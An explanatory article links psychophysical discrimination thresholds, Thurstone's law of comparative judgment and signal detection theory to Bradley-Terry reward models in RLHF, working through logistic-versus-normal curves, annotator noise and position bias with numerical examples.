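# Discrimination thresholds in psychophysics and the modelling of human preference comparisons

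## How are human preferences turned into a reward, and what is a discrimination threshold?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Most people find it easier to compare two outputs than to score each one consistently. But a training algorithm needs a number to maximise, so developers convert the choices into numbers. They do this by assuming how often a person picks the better output when it is better by a given amount.

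Psychologists faced much the same problem in the nineteenth century, with weights and lights instead of chatbot answers. Their field, psychophysics, studies how physical differences relate to what people perceive. A central quantity in it is the discrimination threshold, roughly the smallest difference a person can reliably detect.

### From choices to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked them to choose the clip with the better behaviour. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward for a second network, which learned to act. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

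In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. From rankings on some 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for an answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the imitation-trained model to produce answers that received high numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original version. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

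The reward model's training needs a formula that connects its numbers to the labels, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the idea that each item has a positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. If each strength is e raised to some score r, the chance that a judge picks A over B becomes

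P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Each item has a hidden number r, its latent score, which is the reward in RLHF. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the gap. The link function turns the gap into the probability p of choosing A over B. Here it is the logistic function, usually written σ. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of that choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the gap.

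A reward gap of 1.1 means that 75% of choices go to the better response, or odds of three to one, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%, or nine to one. Gaps add and odds multiply, so if A beats B at three to one and B beats C at three to one, A must beat C at nine to one. This is an empirical claim about how people choose, and it could be false.

### What the fit recovers

Developers choose the scores that minimise the negative log-likelihood of the labels. For a single label, where an annotator chose A over B, this loss is

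loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

When the model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.29 when the model scores the annotator's choice 1.1 higher than the other response, and to 0.11 when it scores that choice 2.2 higher. If the annotator picks the response the model scored 2.2 lower, the loss is 2.3, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

Suppose many annotators judge the same pair and a share s of them choose A. The average loss is −s log σ(g) − (1 − s) log(1 − σ(g)), where g is A's score minus B's. Its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − s, so the loss is lowest when σ(g) equals s. The best-fitting gap is therefore the log-odds of the observed share, which is 1.1 for 75%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. If every annotator chooses A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only the rest of the data or some limit on the network stops the gap from growing.

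A reward model's scores have to fit many pairs at once. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that minimising this loss selects the available Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the fit recovers people's choice probabilities if they choose as Bradley-Terry assumes, and otherwise gives the closest Bradley-Terry approximation.

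The scores have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards until the contractors' sample answers averaged zero. The unit is also a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts a derivation from a perceived score difference that varies randomly around the true gap. If the variation follows a logistic distribution with spread s, the choice probability is σ(gap / s), and Bradley-Terry is the case where s is 1. Reward is therefore measured in units of the noise in the judgments. A reward difference of 1.1 means that one response is better by enough to win three choices in four, and does not correspond to a fixed amount of helpfulness.

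The rate at which two annotators agree differs from the chance that one of them picks the better response. If each picks the better response 75% of the time, independently, they agree on only 62.5% of pairs, made up of 56.25% where both pick the better response and 6.25% where both pick the worse. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. It would be a mistake to read this as one labeller's chance of picking the better response, which would imply a reward gap of about 1. If all pairs were equally hard, each labeller would need to pick the better response about 84% of the time to produce that level of agreement. In practice, some pairs are harder than others. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, and about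 80% of the time on the easiest, where one summary came from a model and the other from a person.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the logistic curve as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. It holds that using the curve does not commit anyone to the view that human values are logistic, or even that they are a single number. Lambert calls the curve a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. Neither source establishes where the approximation is good and where it is bad, but curves measured in experiments help to answer that question.

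### Lifted weights and the psychometric function

Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics in 1860. One of his procedures, the method of right and wrong cases, later became the method of constant stimuli. In this method, the experimenter chooses a standard and a few comparison items in advance, presents each comparison many times in mixed order, and counts the answers.

Urban (1908), in *The Application of Statistical Methods to the Problems of Psychophysics*, ran a very careful version with brass cylinders that looked and felt identical. The cylinders stood on a turntable behind a screen, and the subject lifted them one after another in time to a metronome. The first of each pair weighed 100 g and the second between 84 and 108 g. Seven subjects made 17,850 comparisons in all, judging whether the second weight was heavier or lighter. A subject who felt no difference had to guess and mark the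 answer as a guess, and Urban counted those answers separately. One subject, with 300 judgments at each weight, gave these results:

| Second weight | "Heavier" | "Lighter" | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 g | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.3% |
| 88 g | 2.3% | 92.7% | 5.0% |
| 92 g | 16.0% | 70.0% | 14.0% |
| 96 g | 51.3% | 29.0% | 19.7% |
| 100 g | 68.0% | 17.7% | 14.3% |
| 104 g | 87.0% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| 108 g | 94.3% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

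The share of "heavier" answers climbs gradually, with no weight at which the answers suddenly switch. (It is 68% at 100 g, where the weights were equal, because all the subjects tended to overestimate the second weight. This bias shifts the curve sideways but leaves it smooth.) Urban named such curves psychometric functions, a term still used today. They plot choice probability against the size of a difference. Urban also concluded that a difference beyond which people always answer the same way "is a fiction". Even when the difference was 16 g, far above any plausible threshold, every subject sometimes missed it or got it backwards.

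### Forced choice and the just-noticeable difference

If the curve is smooth, someone has to choose which point on it counts as the threshold. In *The Psychophysics of Movement*, Cattell and Fullerton left that choice to an observer, whom they asked to make an arm movement just noticeably longer than 500 mm. The excess averaged 60.1 mm in one group of a hundred trials and 21.5 mm in another, but the scatter of the movements hardly changed, at 9.8 and 8.9 mm. The observer's idea of "just noticeable" had shifted by a factor of almost three with little change in precision. Cattell and Fullerton also found that people who believed they could perceive the smallest differences tended to be the worst observers.

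Cattell and Fullerton's remedy was forced choice, in which the observer must name one item as greater and cannot answer "doubtful". This also preserves information, because their observers were right more often than wrong even when they had little or no confidence in the answer. The same seems to have been true of the guesses made by Urban's subjects. Cattell and Fullerton measured discrimination as the difference at which the observer is right 75% of the time, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy.

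The just-noticeable difference, or JND, here means the gap at which a judge who is forced to choose picks the better item 75% of the time. Some textbooks define it differently, for instance as the gap at which people report noticing a difference half the time. On the Bradley-Terry curve, the JND is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

For weights near 100 g, the JND of Cattell and Fullerton's nine observers averaged 6.2 g. To be right 99 times in 100, they would have needed a difference of about 21 g. At half the JND, an observer is still right about 63% of the time on either a logistic or a normal curve, and a few hundred judgments would easily be enough to distinguish that from guessing. The threshold is therefore a convenient marker on a smooth curve, not a point below which observers can only guess. Two chatbot answers that differ in quality by half a JND are hard for one annotator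 to separate on one occasion, but a large pool of annotators could still rank them, provided that judgments of quality also follow a smooth curve.

### From thresholds to a scale

Before Fechner wrote, the physiologist Ernst Weber had found that the JND for lifted weights grows in proportion to the weight. Macmillan's textbook section *7.2 Psychophysics* puts the JND at about 1/30 of the weight, so a typical person can just tell 15 g from 15.5 g, and 90 g from 93 g. That would make the JND at 100 g about 3.3 g, little more than half of Cattell and Fullerton's figure. Part of the discrepancy may come from the criterion, since a difference that is "just detectable" is not necessarily the one people judge correctly 75% of the time.

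Thurstone removed that ambiguity in *Three Psychophysical Laws* by stating Weber's law in terms of how often people tell two stimuli apart. For any fixed proportion of attempts other than 0 or 100%, the ratio between the two stimuli is constant. Cattell and Fullerton found that the law did not hold for the extent and force of arm movements, where errors grew more slowly than the stimulus, closer to its square root. They proposed the square root as a replacement law, though Fullerton declined in a footnote to endorse that part of the paper in full.

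Weber's law concerns only physical quantities and how often people confuse them. The step to a scale of sensation came from Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*. Fechner assumed that a very small increase in sensation, dS, is proportional to the relative increase in the stimulus, dR / R. Summing the small increases from the faintest perceptible stimulus R₀ upwards gives

S = k log(R / R₀)

so that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Textbooks often present the same idea as counting JNDs and treating each as one equal step. With Weber's fraction of 1/30, about 55 such steps lead from 15 g to 90 g. Another 55 lead from 90 g to 540 g, if the law holds that far up, and 90 g would then feel like the midpoint. Fechner's assumption is open to doubt, because two differences that people detect equally often need not feel equally large.

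Reward modelling similarly infers how far apart two responses are from how often people confuse them, but it has no physical measurement to rely on. Urban had a balance accurate to a milligram, so the horizontal axis of the weight curves did not depend on anyone's judgment. Responses to a prompt have no equivalent measure. As Thurstone pointed out, a scale built purely from comparisons has no outside standard of a correct judgment, only the proportion of people who judge alike. The horizontal axis is instead a latent score, which is inferred using the link function. An error in that curve therefore distorts the estimated gaps between responses, but it doesn't show up as a bad fit on any single pair, because every share between 0 and 100% corresponds to some gap.

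### Where the logistic curve could fail

Near a gap of zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with a slope of one quarter. It predicts that annotators choose the better response 55% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 50.5% of the time at a gap of 0.02. If annotators instead treat close responses as equal and pick at random, the true curve has a flat stretch around zero that the logistic lacks. Many would call a tie if the form allowed it. Christiano and colleagues allowed ties and counted each one as half a vote for each clip.

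The logistic curve predicts that errors become rarer without limit as the reward gap grows. It predicts one error in a hundred choices at a gap of 4.6 and one in a thousand at 6.9. An annotator who clicks the wrong button once in fifty comparisons will never be that reliable, however bad the worse response is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better response at 95%. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues published for InstructGPT has no such cap.

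## How do Thurstone's model and signal detection theory turn choices into a scale?

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a latent score and a chance of winning, but doesn't explain why the same person might pick A today and B tomorrow. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that how good an item seems varies from one occasion to the next, and that the amount of variation determines how often the better item wins. In the 1950s, signal detection theory built on the same idea, with separate measures for how well a judge can tell items apart and how strongly the judge leans towards one answer.

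### The law of comparative judgment

In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone considers a judge who meets the same item many times. A handwriting sample might look slightly better on one occasion than on another. Thurstone called whatever happens inside the judge a "discriminal process", a deliberately neutral name, because the argument holds whether the process is mental or physiological. A simpler name is perceived quality. Its most common value is the item's latent score, and its standard deviation across occasions is the item's discriminal dispersion. A beautiful sample in an unfamiliar script would probably have a larger dispersion than a plain one, because it's harder to judge.

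Suppose items A and B have latent scores S_A and S_B and dispersions σ_A and σ_B, and that their perceived qualities vary normally. On each occasion the judge gets one perceived quality for A and one for B, and picks the higher. The difference between the two also varies normally. Its mean is the gap, S_A − S_B, and its standard deviation is

√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The judge picks A whenever the difference is positive, so

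P(A over B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This is the Thurstone model's link function.

An experimenter observes the choices and wants the gap, so the formula has to run backwards. The normal deviate of a share p is the x for which Φ(x) = p. It is 0 for 50%, 0.674 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%. If x is the deviate of the share of choices that went to A, then

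S_A − S_B = x √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Thurstone named this equation the law of comparative judgment. In it, the choice share depends on the noise as well as the gap. With a gap of 1, two dispersions of 1 and no correlation, the judge picks A 76% of the time. If B's dispersion rises to 2, the share falls to 67%, although neither latent score has changed. If both dispersions stay at 1 but the correlation is 0.5, the share rises from 76% to 84%, because shared fluctuations cancel out in the comparison.

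Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* gives reasons to expect either a positive or a negative correlation, r. A judge in a generous mood will see both samples as better than usual, which makes r positive. But an unusually fine sample can make the other look worse by contrast, which makes r negative. Thurstone expected this contrast effect to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey, and slight for complicated things like handwriting.

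The derivation also assumes that any perceived difference, however small, decides the choice. Thurstone thought this was probably not quite right for very small differences, but he set the problem aside.

For a single judge, Thurstone made the normal curve part of the definition of the scale, which is whatever spacing of the items makes each item's perceived quality vary normally. This assumption can still be tested, because the distance between two items should be the same whichever third item the experimenter measures them against, and a badly chosen distribution would give inconsistent distances. Thurstone reported that the normal curve did not fit certain stimuli but came reasonably close in most experiments.

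### Five cases

The full equation has too many unknowns. If each pair can have its own correlation, each new pair adds one observed proportion but also one unknown, so the scores can't be determined however much data is collected. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, which mostly get simpler as he adds assumptions.

| Case | What it assumes | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| I | One judge, many repetitions, the same correlation r for all pairs | x √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) |
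| II | Many judges who each judge a pair once, with perceived quality normal across people | The same |
| III | As before, with r = 0 | x √(σ_A² + σ_B²) |
| IV | As before, with dispersions that differ only a little | 0.707 x (σ_A + σ_B) |
| V | As before, with all dispersions equal to σ | 1.414 x σ |

Case I needs at least five items. With five, one item's score can serve as zero and its dispersion as the unit, which leaves nine unknowns (four scores, four dispersions and r). The ten pairs give one more observation than there are unknowns. Case III works with four items, which have six unknowns and six pairs.

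Case II extends the law from one person to a group, so the dispersion now includes disagreement between people as well as each person's wavering. The distribution is also no longer normal by definition, but Thurstone thought normality a safe assumption unless prejudices about particular features of an item split the group.

Thurstone introduced Case IV as an approximation to save arithmetic. It replaces the square root with a simple sum, which makes the equations linear. For dispersions of 1 and 1.5, it gives a gap only 2% too small. Thurstone expected it to be the most useful of the five cases, but computers have since made the saved arithmetic mostly unimportant.

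Case V is the simplest. If both dispersions equal σ and r is zero, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2σ²), or 1.414σ. Taking σ as the unit gives

S_A − S_B = 1.414 x

so a 75% share means a gap of 1.414 × 0.674, or 0.95. That is the JND on this scale. The zero correlation turns out not to matter much here. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that Case V with the same correlation for every pair makes exactly the same predictions as Case V with none. The correlation only rescales the scores, and choice data cannot reveal its value.

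Equal dispersions are a much stronger assumption, and Thurstone warned against making it without an experimental test. *Psychophysical Analysis* describes a test in which observers compare many items with two fixed standards, A and B. The choice shares are then converted to normal deviates. Under Case V, an item's deviate against A differs from its deviate against B by the same amount for every item, so plotting one set of deviates against the other gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Thurstone took the slope as proof of equal dispersions. He also took the straightness as proof of normal noise, which is too strong a claim because logistic noise would give a line that is almost as straight.

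The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure as Case V, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. It has one latent score per response and no separate dispersion, so a reward model trained with it treats an ambiguous response as being as easy to judge as a clear one. InstructGPT's training also pooled its contractors' labels, which adds the assumption of Case II.

### Three responses on two scales

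Suppose annotators make 200 judgments of each pair among three responses. These invented results give the following gaps:

| Pair | Choices of the first-named response | Share | Case V gap | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 120 of 200 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| B and C | 180 of 200 | 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| A and C | 187 of 200 | 93.5% | 2.14 | 2.67 |

When one of two options is chosen 60% of the time, the gap between them in Thurstone's Case V is 0.36, which is the normal deviate of 60% (0.253) multiplied by 1.414. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is the log-odds, ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41.

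The first two rows are enough to place all three responses on a scale. With C at zero, Case V puts B at 1.81 and A at 2.17, while Bradley-Terry puts B at 2.20 and A at 2.60. The third row can then be used to test both models. Case V predicts that A will beat C in 187.5 of 200 judgments and Bradley-Terry predicts 186.2, so the observed 187 fits both.

The Bradley-Terry scale is about 20% longer because it uses a different unit. Dividing each gap by its scale's JND, which is 0.95 for Case V and 1.10 for Bradley-Terry, makes the two scales comparable. A is then 0.38 JNDs above B on the Case V scale and 0.37 on the Bradley-Terry scale, while B is 1.90 JNDs above C on the Case V scale and 2.00 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The two models give nearly the same result for the close pair, but the wide gap is about 5% larger under Bradley-Terry.

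Thurstone pointed out that a share of 99% is a less reliable guide to distance on the scale than a share of 55%. With 100 judgments of each pair, the standard error of the normal deviate is about 0.13 at 55% and 0.37 at 99%. One or two changed answers barely affect the estimate at 55% but can move the estimate at 99% a long way. Thurstone recommended giving the extreme pairs less weight, which fitting by maximum likelihood, as in reward modelling, does automatically.

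### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory began with tasks where the judge gets one item at a time and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tone was present. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the standard version. Each trial produces an internal value, such as apparent loudness, which is higher on average when there is a tone. The judge says yes if the value exceeds a boundary called the criterion. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average values with and without a tone, in units of the standard deviation, which is assumed to be the same in both cases.

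In their example, the values average 0 without a tone and 2 with one, and the standard deviation is 1 in both cases, so d′ is 2. A judge whose criterion is 0.5 says yes on 93% of the trials with a tone and 31% of the trials without one. A stricter judge with a criterion of 1.5 says yes on 69% and 7%. The second judge detects far fewer tones, but the two have the same sensitivity. The deviate of the hit rate minus the deviate of the false-alarm rate gives d′, which is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 for the first judge and 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 for the second.

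The distinction has been useful in radiology. In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently, partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a lenient criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one.

An annotator who marks single responses as acceptable or unacceptable faces the same kind of task, and lenient and strict annotators will disagree even if they perceive quality equally well. Comparing two responses avoids this because the annotator needs no standard for what counts as acceptable, which is one reason to collect choices instead of individual ratings.

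In a two-alternative forced choice, the judge gets an internal value from each item and picks the higher. The values differ by d′ on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, since each value contributes a variance of 1. If the judge has no preference for either position,

proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

This is the same formula as Case V, with d′ as the gap. A d′ of 1 gives 76% correct and a d′ of 2 gives 92%. In the yes-or-no task, an unbiased judge gets only 69% at a d′ of 1, because each trial provides one value instead of two. The formula assumes normal noise with equal standard deviations, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations especially doubtful in some tasks.

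### A habit of favouring the first response

Forced choice does not remove the criterion entirely, since judges can favour a position. According to *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), a reanalysis of published forced-choice experiments, accuracy often depends strongly on whether the target comes first or second.

Suppose an annotator picks the first response unless the second seems better by more than some amount b. If A is better than B by a gap g, then Case V gives

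A shown first: P(A over B) = Φ((g + b) / √2)

A shown second: P(A over B) = Φ((g − b) / √2)

The bias helps A in one order and hurts it equally in the other. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, describe the same pattern in detection, where a bias raises accuracy when the target is in the favoured position and lowers it when the target is in the other position.

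Showing the pair in both orders separates the gap g from the bias b. Say A wins 84% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The corresponding normal deviates are 0.994 and 0.253. Their average, 0.624, is g / √2, so the gap is 0.88. Half their difference, 0.371, is b / √2, so the bias is 0.52. This annotator would pick the first of two equally good responses 64% of the time. Using only one order would have given an estimated gap of 1.41 with A first or 0.36 with A second.

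*The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination* applies the same method to music. Listeners heard two pairs of notes and chose the pair with the wider interval. The analysis computed sensitivity and bias from their choices on trials where the first pair was wider and trials where the second was.

Urban could see such a bias directly because one pair of weights was equal. Nobody knows beforehand that two chatbot responses are equally good, so swapping their order is a useful way to detect the bias. Swapping doesn't reveal whether the annotator habitually clicks on the left or really perceives whichever response comes first as better, because both add the same constant to the comparison.

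In many datasets, the order of the responses is randomised and then ignored. This stops the bias from systematically favouring any response, but it also shrinks the measured gaps between responses. In the example, A wins 72% of the time across both orders, whereas an unbiased annotator with the same sensitivity would choose it 73.4% of the time. The difference is small here but grows with the bias. If A wins 97.7% of the time when first and 30.9% when second, its combined share is 64%, compared with 77% without the bias. Fitting a reward model with a constant for the first position, and leaving that constant out of the reward, can avoid this shrinkage.

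Some researchers doubt that a shifted criterion explains the effect of order. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) proposes that judges have a zone of indifference around zero and guess whenever the perceived difference falls inside it. If the guesses favour one position, accuracy depends on the order. A single pair shown in both orders gives only two choice shares, which is too few to distinguish this account from a shifted criterion. Distinguishing them requires pairs with a range of differences, because judges guess less often as the difference grows.

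### The noise that gives a logistic curve

Normal noise gives Thurstone's curve, but the logistic curve first entered the psychology of choice without any mention of noise. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom, which is equivalent to applying Bradley and Terry's rule to any number of options, so that each option's chance of being chosen is its share of the total strength. If the strengths are 3, 2 and 1, people choose the first option half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth of the time. Without the second option, they choose the first three times in four. The odds between the first and third options are three to one whatever else is available.

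Luce noticed that the axiom's predictions for pairs were almost the same as those of Case V. Yellott reviews the reason. A Thurstone model with independent noise matches the axiom on pairs exactly when the difference between two fluctuations has a logistic distribution. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found a distribution for the individual fluctuations that produces this result, the double exponential, for which

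P(X < x) = exp(−e^(−x))

Many statisticians call it the Gumbel distribution. It has a longer tail above its peak than below.

A race shows why it works. Give each response a strength v = e^r, where r is its latent score, and let each one wait a random time before it finishes. The waiting times are exponential, so at every moment a response that is still waiting has the same chance per second of finishing, and that chance is proportional to v. While both are still waiting, A is v_A / v_B times as likely as B to finish in the next instant. A therefore finishes first with probability

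v_A / (v_A + v_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

which is the logistic curve. To return to perceived quality, take minus the logarithm of each waiting time. The shortest time becomes the highest value, and each value equals r plus double-exponential noise. Picking the response with the higher perceived quality is then the same as picking the winner of the race. The argument works for any number of responses, so this noise reproduces the whole choice axiom.

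Yellott asked whether any other noise would do the same. For pairs, the mirror image of the double exponential, with its long tail below the peak, gives the same logistic curve, and so do some stranger distributions. Once people also choose among three options, the double exponential is the only possibility, provided the fluctuations are independent and have the same distribution for every option. No other noise of this kind matches the predictions of Case V, even for pairs. A good fit of the Bradley-Terry model to pairwise labels is therefore evidence about the difference between two fluctuations, but little evidence about how the perceived quality of a single response varies.

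The double exponential may also be more than a mathematical convenience. Yellott imagines someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk, and then between k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. In a Thurstone model, each cup gets its own random fluctuation, and the person chooses the cup with the highest resulting value. The largest of k double-exponential fluctuations has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by the logarithm of k, so all three drinks gain equally and the probabilities don't change. With normal noise, the largest of k fluctuations varies less than a single one, so extra cups would help whichever drink was already the favourite. Yellott proved that only double-exponential noise avoids such changes in general.

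Because of the lopsided shape, the probability of a ranking can depend on whether people start with the best or the worst item. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone models for ranking*, compares repeatedly picking the best item left with repeatedly picking the worst. If both kinds of pick follow the choice axiom, the two methods give the same probabilities only when people are indifferent between all the items. In a computer search for three items, the probabilities never differed by more than 0.05, so the difference would be very hard to detect. The problem does not arise for InstructGPT's rankings, because the training split them into pairs.

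### The judge's noise as the unit

In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposed using the dispersion of one chosen item as the unit of the whole scale. This unit needs no physical measurement and doesn't depend on Weber's or Fechner's law, so it can apply to handwriting or opinions as well as to weights. Thurstone later called it "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but stressed that the method still provides checks of internal consistency.

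The choices alone cannot determine the unit of the scale, because doubling every gap and every dispersion leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Yellott notes that choice experiments can at most identify the type of noise, never its true mean or variance. A 90% share therefore corresponds to a gap of 1.81 if the unit is the dispersion of one item, 1.28 if it is the standard deviation of the difference, and 2.20 in the Bradley-Terry model. The psychologist Edward Thorndike used the standard deviation of the difference to scale handwriting before Thurstone's law.

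A scale of this kind requires judges who make mistakes. A judge who perceived quality without noise would always choose the better response, so the choices would reveal the order of the responses but not the distances between them.

Smaller differences in noise matter too. Thurstone suggested that practice reduces an observer's dispersions. Two lights look about as bright to a practised observer as to a beginner, but the practised observer tells them apart more often. Suppose one team of annotators prefers response A to response B 75% of the time, and a second team perceives the same difference in quality with half as much noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the second team will prefer A 90% of the time. A reward model trained on the first team's labels should give the two responses rewards 1.1 apart, and one trained on the second team's labels should give them rewards 2.2 apart, although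 both teams judged the same responses and perceived the same difference between them.

This affects training whenever the reward is traded off against something with its own unit. For example, InstructGPT's training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and the size of this penalty does not depend on how consistent the annotators are. If more careful annotators double all the reward gaps and the developers keep the same penalty weight, this has the same effect as halving the weight under the old rewards. The trained model can then drift further, even though nobody has changed their mind about which responses are better or by how much.

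## How different are the logistic and normal curves, and can choice data tell them apart?

Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley-Terry model fitted the three invented responses in the previous section about equally well. This is typical, because the normal and logistic curves are so close over most of their range that ordinary amounts of choice data can't distinguish them. The curves differ most in relative terms when one item wins nearly every time, where a difference of one percentage point can change the inferred gap by a quarter.

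### The two curves side by side

The two scales use different units, so a comparison has to start by matching them. One way is to give the curves the same slope at a gap of zero, which makes them agree about very close pairs. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 there. A normal curve Φ(cg), where g is the gap, has a slope of 0.399c, so c must be 0.627. The two curves then predict these shares of choices for the better item:

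| Gap | Logistic | Normal | Logistic error rate | Normal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.5% | 1 in 3.7 | 1 in 3.8 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.5% | 1 in 8.4 | 1 in 9.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 1 in 56 | 1 in 164 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.99% | 1 in 404 | 1 in 12,000 |

The predicted shares differ by at most 1.8 percentage points, at a gap of about 2.75. A slightly flatter normal curve, with c = 0.588, stays within one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere.

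The error rates differ much more. Between gaps of 4 and 6, errors become about 7 times rarer on the logistic curve and about 70 times rarer on the normal curve. This is what people mean when they say the logistic curve has heavier tails.

A reward model works in the other direction, from observed shares to gaps. With the slopes matched at zero, the same share gives these gaps:

| Observed share | Logistic gap | Normal gap |
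|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.05 |
| 98.2% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 99.4% | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 4.9 |

If annotators choose the better response 99.4% of the time, it is ahead by 5.1 on the logistic curve and 4.0 on the normal curve. Raising the rate to 99.9% adds 1.8 to that lead on the logistic curve but only 0.9 on the normal curve.

### How many votes would separate them?

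Suppose somebody knew that the gap between two responses was exactly 4. The logistic curve predicts that the better one wins 98.2% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 99.4%. The number of votes needed to tell these apart follows from the standard formula for testing a proportion:

n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the logistic prediction and p₁ the normal one. The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting the logistic curve to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of rejecting it if the normal curve is correct. The test needs about 750 votes on this one pair.

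At a gap of 4, the logistic curve predicts 13 or 14 errors in 750 votes, and the normal curve predicts 4 or 5. A researcher who rejected the logistic curve after seeing six errors or fewer would do so about 2% of the time if the logistic curve were true and about 82% of the time if the normal curve were. A similar test would need about 4,000 votes at a gap of 2 and more than 100,000 at a gap of 1.

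In practice, even 750 votes would not tell the two curves apart, because nobody knows the gap beforehand and either curve can fit any share of votes on a single pair. If the better response wins 99.4% of the votes, the normal curve implies a gap of 4.0 and the logistic curve a gap of 5.1.

### What a third item adds

A third item makes a test possible because the gaps between items have to add up, as in the earlier example with three responses. Along the chain from A to B to C, log-odds add under the logistic curve, while normal deviates add under the normal curve. The two rules generally give different predictions for A against C, and applying them doesn't require knowing the gaps in advance.

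| A over B, and B over C | A over C if log-odds add | A over C if normal deviates add |
|---|---|---|
| 60% each | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 75% each | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 90% each | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| 95% each | 99.72% | 99.95% |

In the 75% row, the logistic curve gives odds of nine to one, or 90%. The normal deviate for 75% is 0.674, and doubling it gives 1.349, which corresponds to 91.1%.

The two curves' predictions differ less when the gaps have to be estimated from choice shares than when the gaps are known. Suppose A is chosen over B 88.1% of the time, and B over C equally often. Under the logistic curve, each share corresponds to a gap of 2, so A should be chosen over C 98.2% of the time. Under the normal curve, each share corresponds to a gap of slightly less than 2, so the prediction is 99.1% rather than the 99.4% for a known gap of 4. The shares for A over B and B over C are also uncertain,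 which makes the curves harder to tell apart. A researcher would need roughly 1,900 votes on each of the three pairs to have an 80% chance of rejecting the logistic curve when the normal curve is true.

With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but only n − 1 gaps to estimate, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent checks. Two items give no checks, three give one and six give ten.

### Three hundred students and six universities

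These checks can be weak on real data. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models in which the chance of a choice depends only on the gap, which statisticians call linear models. The running example is a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities in pairs, choosing where they would rather spend a semester abroad. They could also express no preference, and for the simplest analysis Cattelan counted each such answer as half a choice for each university in the pair.

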